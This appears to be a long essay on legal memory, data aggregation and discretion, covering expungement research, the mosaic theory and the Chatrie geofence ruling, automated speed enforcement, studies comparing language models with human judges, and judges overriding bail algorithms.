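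The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger made the broader case in his book *Delete* (2009). In an article for privacy professionals, Mayer-Schönberger (2010) observes that for millennia people forgot easily and remembered only with effort. In a review of *Delete*, Parsons identifies two harms that the book attributes to the reversal of this pattern. Whoever holds the records gains power over the people in them, and distance in time disappears, so an old mistake looks as fresh as a new one.

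*Should Information Have an Expiration Date?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes Mayer-Schönberger's proposal to give files expiration dates. Anyone saving a file would have to enter a date as well as a name, and the system would delete the file on that date. Users could change the date at any time. The scheme suits people's own photographs better than official judgments, because an agency that wants to keep its files can choose a distant date.

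### The case for remembering

*Delete* tells the story of Stacy Snyder, a trainee teacher who blamed the loss of her teaching certificate on an online photograph of herself drinking at a party. *When Folly Is Forever*, a review from the Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington, answers that her trouble came from blurring public and private life, and that a little self-censorship might do people good. This is a reasonable reply about photographs that people choose to post, but it is less help to someone with a court record, who didn't choose to publish it.

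A stronger reason to keep records is that other people may need protection. If a landlord harasses a tenant every three years and the housing agency deletes complaints after two, the agency will treat each complaint as the first. Each tenant will have to persuade an official who has no reason to suspect a pattern. Similarly, a woman who has reported a violent partner shouldn't have to convince every new police officer all over again. Paper files gave a fresh start to people who moved to a new town, including those who moved in order to do the same thing again.

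Blanchette and Johnson accept much of this. They write that people who never have to answer for their actions over time won't develop the sense of responsibility that a democracy also needs. Lasting records can help the accused as well, for instance by proving that they paid a debt or that a court acquitted them.

Another objection to forgetting is practical. If one lender deletes old defaults and its rival keeps them, the rival gains an advantage, and the defaults can still count against the borrower. A rule requiring deletion therefore has to cover everyone who holds a copy, which is hard once a record has been on the internet.

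These arguments don't all apply to the same records. The need to protect tenants supports keeping complaints available to housing inspectors, but not showing a thirty-year-old shoplifting conviction to every employer. Lawmakers who want to give people a second chance but still keep track of those who are dangerous therefore tend to restrict who can see a record rather than delete it.

### Forgetting on request

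Expungement, the legal removal of a conviction from a person's public record, used to depend almost entirely on individual requests. Prescott and Starr (2021), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, examined how well this worked in Michigan, where people with very few convictions could apply after waiting at least five years and a judge would decide. The state gave them anonymised data that included the sealed records, which researchers can rarely study. They compared people who obtained expungement with similar people who didn't, and followed their wages before and after.

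Only 6.5% of eligible people obtained expungement within five years of becoming eligible, mainly because so few applied. Some people didn't know they could apply. Others lacked a lawyer, couldn't afford the fees and the time off work, or wanted nothing more to do with the courts.

Of those who succeeded, 4.2% were convicted of a new crime within five years and 0.6% of a violent one, which compares well with the general population. Their wages rose by more than 22% within a year relative to their earlier trend, mostly because unemployed people found jobs and people with little work found more.

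The low crime rate is evidence against the fear that expungement, as Michigan practised it, hid dangerous people from the public. It can't show that expungement made anyone safer, since these people had already stayed out of trouble for years and then satisfied a judge. The wage figures also can't show that expungement raised earnings, because people may apply for it just when they are ready to look for a better job, and would have earned more anyway.

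Amanda Agan and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, studied laws that clear records for whole groups of people. They found that removing an existing record did not improve employment or earnings on average. Work through gig platforms, which often check an applicant's background but don't interview them, was an exception. Their explanation for the average result is that a record does most of its damage early, when it pushes someone onto a worse career path, and that clearing it years later can't easily undo this.

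### Forgetting by machine

"Clean slate" laws remove the need to apply to have a conviction sealed. A program searches the state's records and seals convictions that meet the legal conditions, such as the type of offence and the number of years without another conviction. Prescott and Starr list Pennsylvania as the first state to pass such a law, in 2018, followed by Utah, California and New Jersey in 2019 and Michigan in 2020. About a dozen states now have one.

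Pennsylvania's program sealed records for more than a million people in its first year. Michigan's started in April 2023, and state officials expected it to clear convictions for more than a million people too. At the rate Prescott and Starr found, if 1,000 eligible people had to apply, about 65 would get expungements within five years, while an automatic program that missed one eligible person in ten would clear 900.

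Using machines doesn't have to mean that old convictions stay visible for longer, because the same searchable database that exposes them also makes it possible to seal them in bulk. A court that relied on paper and petitions could not have sealed records on this scale, because somebody had to find each file, read it and hold a hearing.

Sealing hides a record from most employers and landlords, but the police and courts can generally still see it. Private companies that sell background checks may hold copies from before the sealing, and newspapers keep their stories. Agan and colleagues' results suggest that clearing records this late is unlikely to bring people much economic benefit. A state might still owe people a clean record after enough years, whether or not it raises their pay.

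### Judges who can't forget

Judging people from memory isn't always kinder than judging them from a database. A clerk may forget a stranger's theft within a week but hold a neighbour's theft against him for forty years. Judges often can't disregard something they have just learned, even when the law requires them to.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), tested this on 265 American judges at five training conferences. The judges decided short written cases. For each case, some judges read a version without the inadmissible information and others read a version with it. In most cases, the second group first ruled on whether the law allowed them to use the information. The table compares the judges who never saw the information with those who saw it and, where they had to rule, excluded it.

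| What the judges had to disregard | Result measured | Did not see it | Saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's offer to settle for $175,000 | Average award | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's offer to settle for $10 million | Average award | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's damaging admission to his lawyer | Found for plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
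| Plaintiff's 14-year-old fraud conviction | Average award | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What the police found in a search | Upheld the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The last two differences are small enough to be chance. The result for the old fraud conviction falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the remaining differences meet it.

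The plaintiff was a mechanic who had lost the use of an arm because of a faulty machine. Years earlier, he had been convicted of swindling elderly people out of their savings. American evidence rules generally exclude convictions more than ten years old, and 61 of the 73 judges who learned of this one ruled it out. Their median award was still $400,000, compared with $500,000 from judges who knew nothing about it, so the conviction probably reduced his award even after the date the law had set for forgetting it.

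These cases were hypothetical, and some of the groups were small. The sentencing result came from only about a dozen judges on each side. The two reassuring results are also uncertain, since the search experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting a real difference of ten percentage points. Wistrich and colleagues considered whether judges could have ignored the information but chose to use it in the interests of justice. They found this hard to believe about the settlement offers, because no obvious idea of justice would make a judge award less after a low offer and more after a high one.

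One recommendation is to have one judge handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence while another decides the case. The second judge then never learns what should be disregarded, which is more reliable than asking a judge to forget it. Software could give a court the same protection more cheaply. If a program never receives the field that contains old convictions, that field can't influence its verdict.

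Other information, such as a two-year gap in someone's employment, may still reveal the past. If a language model reads whole case files and the court tells it to disregard an old conviction, the court is relying on the kind of instruction that failed with many of these judges. It would be better to remove the passage first, or at least to run the same cases with and without it and compare the rulings, as Wistrich and colleagues did.

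### Choosing how long to remember

A traffic officer couldn't remember every driver he stopped, and the town couldn't order him to forget them, so nobody had to justify how quickly he forgot. When the town buys a camera, somebody sets how many days the system keeps each photograph. If the council doesn't choose, the supplier's default becomes the town's policy. Keeping every photograph is also a choice, and a driver can fairly ask the council to explain it.

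Blanchette and Johnson doubt that any universal principle could determine how long to keep each kind of record, because ideas about what is sensitive vary from place to place. They would let local data protection authorities set the exact periods. Those authorities would need to know how long an old fault helps to predict a new one, which better data can settle. They would also have to make a moral judgment, which data can't settle, about how long a person should have to answer for the old fault.

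They should also compare the records the institution keeps with those it expects the other side to keep. Under Robodebt, people had to explain wages from years for which the government had told them they needn't keep payslips. A department that wants to reopen old years could keep the evidence from those years that would clear people, or stop making accusations once that evidence is gone.

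## Aggregation: many harmless facts combined

A neighbour notices that a woman leaves home early every Tuesday. A parking attendant sees her car outside the hospital, a shop assistant sells her a headscarf, and a colleague knows she has cut her hours. None of them has learned anything very private. Someone who knew all four facts would guess she has cancer, which she may not have told her parents. The guess could also be wrong, since she may be driving her sister to treatment.

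This is aggregation, combining many facts about one person so that together they reveal more than each does alone. Gossips and detectives have always done it. But the facts about this woman would normally stay apart, because four people hold them and have no reason to share them with each other. A computer can join them with almost no effort if the records share something like a name, a number plate or a phone number. *When Enough is Enough* explains that separate pieces of surveillance data can, over time, form a picture of someone's habits and relationships.

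Machines also greatly reduce the work of collecting the facts. Following one driver round the clock for 28 days takes police at least 84 eight-hour shifts, or 168 if officers work in pairs. A GPS tracker only requires someone to attach it to the car and read the results.

Taking names off the records protects people less than it seems to. Suppose a city has a million phones, and one in a hundred is in a given district at a given hour. If you know one district and hour in which a person was present, about 10,000 other phones fit. A second sighting in a different district leaves about 100 others, a third leaves about one, and a fourth almost certainly leaves none. With *N* phones and a share *p* that fits each sighting, the number of other phones left after *k* sightings is roughly:

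*N* × *p*^*k*

Real journeys are less independent than this. Couples and colleagues travel together, so some sightings rule out far fewer people. But a record of where a phone spends every night comes close to giving an address.

### What an officer could have seen

American courts have heard the mere substitution argument applied to police surveillance. The argument is that the police may watch anyone in public, so a device that records what an officer could have seen changes nothing. A court that accepts it will find that no "search" took place and that the police therefore need no warrant.

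In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers had followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin with the help of a beeper, a small radio transmitter. The Supreme Court found that this was not a search, because anybody can see a car on a public road. The defendant warned that the same reasoning would let the police track every citizen. The Court replied that different principles might apply if technology ever made such surveillance possible.

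Six years later, in a case about freedom of information rather than police searches, the Court was more protective of compiled records. Journalists in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989) had asked the FBI for a man's rap sheet, which lists his arrests, charges and convictions. Much of the information in a rap sheet is already public at various courthouses, but the Court let the FBI withhold the rap sheet because a summary held in one place threatens privacy in a way that scattered files do not. Surden makes the same point about paper court records.

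In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. The Supreme Court decided the case on the narrow ground that they had trespassed on the vehicle. But five justices, in two opinions, thought that tracking someone for so long invaded his privacy, even though he had driven on public roads. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that people had never expected the police to record a car's every movement for weeks, since in practice the police couldn't.

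*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied this thinking to phones. Police investigating robberies obtained records of the cell sites that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

### The mosaic theory and the missing line

The appeals court in the *Jones* case reasoned that 28 days of tracking added up to a search even if no single day did. Orin Kerr named this the "mosaic theory". *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) contrasts it with the older "sequential" approach, in which a court examines each step of an investigation separately. If an officer sees an expensive stereo in a flat, moves it to find the serial number and copies the number down, the court considers each act in turn. The mosaic theory allows the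 whole to be a search even when no step is, which the sequential approach does not. *A Shattered Looking Glass*, by David Gray and Danielle Citron, says the theory holds that people can reasonably expect privacy in a quantity of information without expecting it in the parts. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) gives the example of a car that police might track for three minutes without a warrant, but not for three months.

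Kerr accepts that the theory responds to a real problem, the way new tools upset the balance between police and citizens, but he objects that nobody can say where the line falls. Judges would have to decide how long is too long, whether a day of GPS tracking and a day of camera footage count together, and whether to add up what different officers learned in different investigations. Any fixed limit also invites evasion. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, asks whether police could take six days and 23 hours of records, and then do it again, if a week of records counts as a search.

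A deeper difficulty he raises is that how much a new fact reveals depends on what the investigator already knows. The car outside the hospital means little to the parking attendant but a great deal to the colleague who has noticed the headscarf. A limit in days or hours can't take account of this.

In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin described work with three colleagues that used machine learning to investigate whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and, if so, at what point a mosaic forms. Measurement could help judges who now rely on intuition. But even if they knew exactly how much each extra day of surveillance reveals, they would still have to decide how much the police should be allowed to know.

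Courts did not settle the matter after *Carpenter*. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey of later cases, reads that decision as a rejection of the sequential approach, while Kerr thinks it left the question open. In 2012, Kerr advised judges who wanted more protection to rule that certain steps are always searches. His model was *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which the Supreme Court extended the Fourth Amendment to electronic eavesdropping on a call from a phone booth.

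### *Chatrie*: two hours of data

On May 20, 2019, a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and camera footage suggested that he had been talking on a phone as he approached, but the police could find out nothing more. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose which phones were near a certain place at a certain time. Google could do so because of Location History, a feature that more than 500 million people had turned on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The Supreme Court describes how the police and Google carried out the warrant:

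1. Google supplied location records, without names, for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
2. For nine of the 19, it supplied two hours of movements, inside and outside the circle.
3. It gave the police the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards.

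The warrant gave officers very little guidance on how to shorten the list. They first asked for the fuller data on all 19 phones, and settled for nine only because Google insisted. Three of the nine phones had travelled to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

Two hours of Location History is hard to compare with the seven days of records in *Carpenter* by duration alone. Carpenter's phone produced about 101 location points a day, or 707 in a week. Location History logged about 720 a day, or about 60 in two hours, and each point was far more precise.

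The trial judge found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the appeals court then held that there had been no search at all. In a passage reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the panel described the data as an "individual trip viewed in isolation", too little to show what Chatrie did repeatedly or what he never did. The panel used the mosaic theory against the person under surveillance. If only the combined data deserve protection, the police are free to collect a small part of them. When the whole appeals court reheard the case, it split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

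On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, refused to set a minimum quantity of data below which the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply. Even one trip can be private if it is to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the rug has still searched the house, and in *Katz* the police had recorded just 18 minutes of conversation. A minimum would also be hard to apply. If it were six hours, it would be unclear whether an officer could request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

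Her most important reason is that officers with a complete database lose little by taking only two hours of it, because they can choose any two hours with hindsight.

This helps to answer Justice Neil Gorsuch's version of the substitution argument. He asked why it is a search to track Chatrie digitally for an hour or two, when an officer could have tailed him for the same time without a warrant. Gorsuch was criticising the majority's "reasonable expectation of privacy" test, and he voted for Chatrie on a different ground, that the records were Chatrie's own property. An officer could have tailed Chatrie that afternoon only if somebody had already suspected him, and nobody did. With Google's records, the police could decide more than three weeks later whose movements that afternoon to trace. To do the same with officers, they would have had to tail every user of Location History, day and night,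 in case one of them later committed a crime.

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business. It argued that Chatrie had volunteered his location data by turning on Location History. The majority disagreed because Google had prompted users repeatedly, sometimes warning that their devices would not work correctly without the feature, and had not told them in the prompt how often it would record their position.

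Alito wrote the main dissent. He argued that two hours of location data centred on a credit union, a public place, revealed far less than the records in *Carpenter*, and that Chatrie had chosen to share this data. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined him on these points. In a short separate dissent, she said she did not object to *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent arguing that the Supreme Court should never have taken the case, since the ruling was very unlikely to help Chatrie and Google had already changed its system.

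Alito, writing only for himself, added that bank and card records can show which churches people give to and which clinics they visit, yet the police can still obtain them without a warrant. The majority answered, following *Carpenter*, that location records reveal far more than bank records, and that people don't really share them because ordinary use of a phone creates them. But a year of purchases may reveal as much about someone as a year of journeys. The argument about sharing is also hard to confine to phones, since few people can manage without a bank card.

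The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It sent the case back to the appeals court to consider whether the police had good enough grounds at each step and whether the warrant defined the search narrowly enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps failed, because officers rather than a judge chose whose data to examine. Chatrie argues that the first step also failed, because Google had to scan the records of millions of people. Kerr answers that a scan reveals nothing about the people it doesn't match, just as trying a key that doesn't turn reveals nothing about the room behind the door.

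Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing from the ruling. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), courts will probably keep admitting the evidence because the police acted in good faith. Since July 2025 Google has stored Location History on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Many other companies' apps still collect users' locations.

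### Does the line still matter?

For phone location records, *Chatrie* removes the need for a line between short and long surveillance by protecting even the shortest record. Kerr's brief had urged the justices to reject the mosaic theory and any such line, and they did reject a minimum length. But Kerr had concluded that there was probably no search, because Chatrie had opted in. The majority shared his worry about drawing lines but ruled that there was a search. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a commentary by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice.

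That seems premature, because Kagan's argument about the database is also about aggregation. Two hours of data worried her partly because they came from a record of everything, so the full record still affects how the law treats a small portion of it.

Her solution also works only where a court is willing to protect the first observation. No court is likely to require a warrant before an officer reads a number plate in the street. Suppose the town with the speed camera installs cameras at forty junctions and stores every plate that passes. Each reading records something an officer could have seen. A court that wanted to protect drivers from a year of stored readings would have to say how many are too many, or apply the rule at a different point. For example, it might let an officer check the plate in front of him but require a warrant to search the stored readings for where a car had been.

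Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, list plate readers, drones and face recognition at protests as open questions. They note that Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had tracked a car only on public roads, which could leave surveillance of public places outside the new rule. They find it illogical to require a warrant for tracking people inside a church but not for recording everyone who walks in. They add that agencies often avoid warrants by buying data from brokers, which the Court did not address.

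### Permission for each fact and permission for all of them

The moral mistake in the substitution argument is simpler than the legal question of what counts as a search. A person who is free to observe each of a thousand facts isn't necessarily free to collect them all, just as a doctor may be right to prescribe either of two drugs but wrong to prescribe both.

We can tell how far a permission extends from the reasons for it. We let people notice when a neighbour leaves home because a single departure reveals little, and because it would be absurd to make them look away. Neither reason applies to someone who logs every departure for a year. The log reveals a great deal, and people don't have to look away to avoid keeping one.

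A colleague who suddenly realises from these four facts that the woman may be ill has done nothing wrong. The colleague was entitled to know each fact, and combining them is only thinking. That doesn't excuse an employer who gathers the same facts on purpose, or who dismisses the woman because of them.

There can be a difference between a few harmless facts and many combined, even though nobody can say which fact is one too many. Similarly, nobody can name the day on which a child becomes mature enough to vote, so the law picks a birthday. Kerr's objection about the lack of a sharp line is still a serious one for a legal test, because officers need to know in advance whether they must get a warrant. It is a good reason to prefer simple rules, even somewhat arbitrary ones, to case-by-case judgments about mosaics.

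Aggregation is still not always wrong. Detectives solve crimes by putting small facts together, and a journalist who matches a minister's meetings with his donors' contracts may do the public a service. But the collection needs its own justification, which depends on its purpose, whose lives it exposes and who can check it. Suppose a housing officer was allowed to consult any of a dozen public registers but usually looked at one or two. If a program now checks all twelve for every applicant, the agency has to explain why it needs the resulting profile to allocate flats, because the officer's permission to make each search doesn't justify combining them all.

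Geofence warrants show how easily institutions skip that step when combining records takes little effort. Google received its first in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Richard Salgado, who helped create Google's policy on them, told Kerr that they were little more than "investigative lottery tickets", that police abandoned many before the final stage, and that successes were rare. If he is right, the police obtained the movements of many bystanders and made few arrests. A detective who had to spend 84 shifts on each attempt would have asked much sooner whether it was worth the work.

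## Discretion: what is lost and gained without it

A detective who decides that a lead isn't worth 84 shifts is using discretion, and so is an officer who lets a speeding driver off with a warning. An experiment that Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented in 2013 suggests that automating a law doesn't remove discretion from it, though people often assume it does. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, 52 programmers working separately each wrote a program to count speeding violations and issue mock tickets. They all had the speed of a car throughout an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route. Some programs issued no tickets. At the other extreme, a program issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

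The programmers were third-year students at West Point, the US military academy. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), one group had to enforce "the letter of the law", another had to enforce its intent, and the rest got a spoken briefing and a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains that enforcing the intent meant tolerating minor infractions. Students who followed the letter of the law often wrote programs that issued far more tickets than a police officer would have. Shay and colleagues concluded that programs like these will vary widely unless a legislature or police authority takes precautions, such as writing a careful specification and testing the code rigorously.

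It may seem odd that anyone could disagree about whether one number is larger than another. But suppose a car in a 30 mph zone reports its speed every second. It does 32 mph for 40 seconds, slows to 30 for 5 seconds, then does 37 for 20 seconds. A programmer could defend any of these rules:

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for every reading over the limit | 60 |
| One for every unbroken stretch over the limit | 2 |
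| One for every stretch more than 5 mph over | 1 |
| One for every stretch more than 10 mph over | 0 |

The speed limit doesn't settle which rule is right, because whoever wrote it was thinking of officers with radar guns, who take one reading and write one ticket. There was also a practical reason for some tolerance, since the car in the experiment went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to it.

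Discretion moved from the officer to the programmer. An officer decides about one driver at the roadside, after hearing the excuse, while a programmer has to decide about everybody months earlier and guess what excuses there will be. As Hartzog told Ars Technica, automated enforcement means that "you have to be able to predict different circumstances".

The people who now hold the discretion may also have no authority to use it. Nobody elected the West Point students or trained them in law, and a town that buys its cameras from a contractor may likewise be giving discretion to people with neither qualification. Robohub reports that the researchers wanted a standards body for automated enforcement and code that anyone can examine. Harry Surden, who chaired the session, pointed out that the tax program TurboTax already contains many legal judgments that the American tax authority accepts largely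 without question.

When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she said she would if she could add a secret exception for herself. Sparks and Jayaram hoped automation would free people from the will of officials, but her answer shows that people could still be subject to the will of programmers. An exception in the code is at least written down, so if the town publishes the program, a driver can find the exception and complain about it. That is much harder to do with an officer's habit of waving his friends through.

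Speeding is a strict liability offence, which means that a driver is guilty whatever the reason for going too fast. Practical Ethics suggests that lawmakers may accept such blunt offences only because they assume, or even hope, that officers will overlook some violations. If so, a program that follows the letter of the law enforces it more strictly than lawmakers intended.

### A model that follows the law every time

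A speed camera needs someone to choose its tolerance in advance. A language model can read a vague standard and the facts of a case, so it could in principle use discretion as a judge does. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran ran two experiments that bear on whether it would.

The earlier study borrowed its materials from *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016), in which American federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers adapted a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported or opposed the conviction. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character.

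Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same task as 31 judges and compared their decisions. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done in the same experiment, while the judges did the opposite. *Judge AI* also reports that the model and the judges agreed most of the time. They diverged mainly when precedent supported the conviction of a sympathetic defendant, which GPT-4o always upheld but the judges did not always uphold.

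Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary drafted by the model Claude and edited by Posner and Saran, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

The second experiment used a car accident case from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024), in which 61 federal judges decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law should govern a lawsuit. The accident happened in one of these states, and the people involved lived in the other. Half the versions put the court in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The others put it in South Dakota, which has a looser standard and applies the law of the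 state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran's paper on this experiment, reports that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases, against 52% for the judges. There were only two states to choose from, so choosing at random would have been right half the time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party.

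### Were the judges wise or just wrong?

Lawyers call a judge who decides strictly by rules and precedents a formalist. A realist thinks that judges do, and sometimes should, depart from the rules for moral or practical reasons. On a formalist view, GPT-5 was the better judge. Posner and Saran lean toward the realist view. In *Judge AI*, as quoted in Norton and Rapoport's 2025 column for bankruptcy lawyers, they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They also argue that because GPT-4o decided as the students did, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students judge better than professionals do.

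But experienced judges may be better than students overall and still be worse in some of the places where they differ, since judges can pick up bad habits as well as wisdom over a long career. In the war crimes results, the judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when precedent was against it than when precedent supported it, a pattern that is hard to admire on any theory.

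The accident experiment gives even less support to the idea that judges were being wise. If they had departed from the law out of mercy, they should have helped the more sympathetic party, and they didn't. Some judges who applied the South Dakota standard may have been using the freedom it gave them, as Posner and Saran allow. But Klerman and Spamann report in a blog summary posted by Lutzi (2023) that judges with the looser standard tended to decide by the place of the accident, as if they had the fixed rule. They also found some bias towards plaintiffs under both the standard and the rule. This looks more like habit and confusion than a considered judgment that the law would work badly here.

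Choosing between two states' laws is a technical question, though, and few people would expect mercy to play much part in the answer. The experiment shows that a model can apply a rule more reliably than judges do in a case where the answer is fairly clear, but it can't show how valuable a judge's discretion is when following the rule would be cruel.

In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that models turn out to be formalists because they learn law from its "official story", the published opinions in which judges present their decisions as following from the rules. Those opinions may leave out the considerations that actually moved the judge. If this is right, a model trained on them imitates how judges justify their decisions rather than how they reach them.

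Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. People tended to balance the legal rule against the justice of the case, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

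These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might balance law and justice better, though nothing in the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that this happens by itself. In the experiments, the choice between law and justice depended on whoever wrote the instructions, much as the number of speeding tickets depended on the programmer.

The models in Katz and Zamir's experiments also varied much less than people did from one decision to the next. But a model that is perfectly consistent on one carefully prepared set of case papers can still give inconsistent answers about what a word means. Courts constantly face questions about the ordinary meaning of words. An American appeals judge, for example, recently asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that language models' answers to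 such questions are unstable and differ from people's.

This casts doubt on step 2 of the mere substitution argument, which requires the machine to give the same verdicts. If half the judges choose Kansas and half choose Nebraska, no program can match them all, and any consistent program will change the results for a large share of the people who come to court. Someone who thinks GPT-5's rulings are an improvement may be right, but they are then arguing to reform how courts decide.

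### Nine miles an hour over

Florida highway patrol officers are supposed to set a speeding driver's fine by the driver's speed, but they often write down a lower speed than they saw. Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, report that nearly a third of Florida's speeding tickets are for exactly 9 mph over the limit, just below the point where the fine goes up by $75. Fewer than 1% are for 8 or 10 mph over, and drivers' actual speeds are very unlikely to cluster this way.

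Goncalves and Mello studied about 1.7 million tickets from 2007 to 2016, written by 1,960 officers. Officers who work the same area on the same shift differ a great deal in how often they give this discount, so whether a driver gets it depends partly on luck. That allowed the researchers to compare what drivers did after meeting a strict officer or a lenient one. An extra $125 on the fine lowered the chance of another traffic offence in the following year by 1.6 percentage points, and also made a crash slightly less likely. (In Fresno, larger fines made no clear difference.)

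They then estimated that reoffending would fall by 2.2% if every ticketed driver had to pay the full fine, as a machine might require. For every 1,000 drivers who reoffend under the officers' discretion, about 978 would reoffend without it.

About half of that improvement would come from more drivers paying more. The other half depends on which drivers officers gave the discount to. Officers tended to impose the full fine on the worst drivers. If everyone had received the discount, the drivers fined in full would have reoffended about 15% more often than the rest. But bad drivers also changed least after a heavy fine, so officers were giving the discount to the people on whom the full fine would have worked best.

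Goncalves and Mello observe that this fits an ordinary idea of fairness, on which worse drivers deserve harsher treatment, and they take no firm position on whether the state should prefer fairness or fewer offences. It seems reasonable for a state to accept a 2.2% difference in order to go easier on fairly careful drivers. But many careful drivers didn't get that leniency. A careful driver who met a strict officer paid the full fine, while a worse driver might have met a lenient officer.

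A program could give the discount more evenly, for example by reducing the fine for anyone with a clean record, but it would not reproduce everything the officers did. Even among drivers with no previous offence, the officers were better than chance at picking out likely reoffenders, so they must have been responding to something other than the record. Perhaps it was how the driver behaved when stopped, which a camera would not record.

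The officers' method also distorts the official figures, because they show mercy by writing down a false speed. A legislator who wants to know whether the limit is sensible, or the fine too high, will find records of many people driving at exactly 9 mph over. A written rule that discounted the fine for a first offence would be just as merciful and would keep the records accurate.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

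Bail decisions give a cleaner measure of how well people use discretion. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on a prediction of whether the defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released. That prediction can be checked only for defendants whom judges release, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done.

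In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated its use. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could have done this while also reducing racial disparities.

These figures compare an algorithm with judges working alone. In many courts, the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation and may override it, in the hope that the two together will do better than either alone. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether this happened in a large mid-Atlantic city. Their data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

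A strict judge will have fewer defendants who misbehave on release because she releases fewer people, so a low number doesn't show that she predicts well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants, and 20% of those miss court or get arrested. If the rate would have been only 17% among the 70% whom the algorithm rates safest, her decisions to override the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct. The researchers had to estimate the second figure because some of those defendants were in jail. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the more lenient judges had released people like the ones whom stricter judges detained.

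Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, overriding raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

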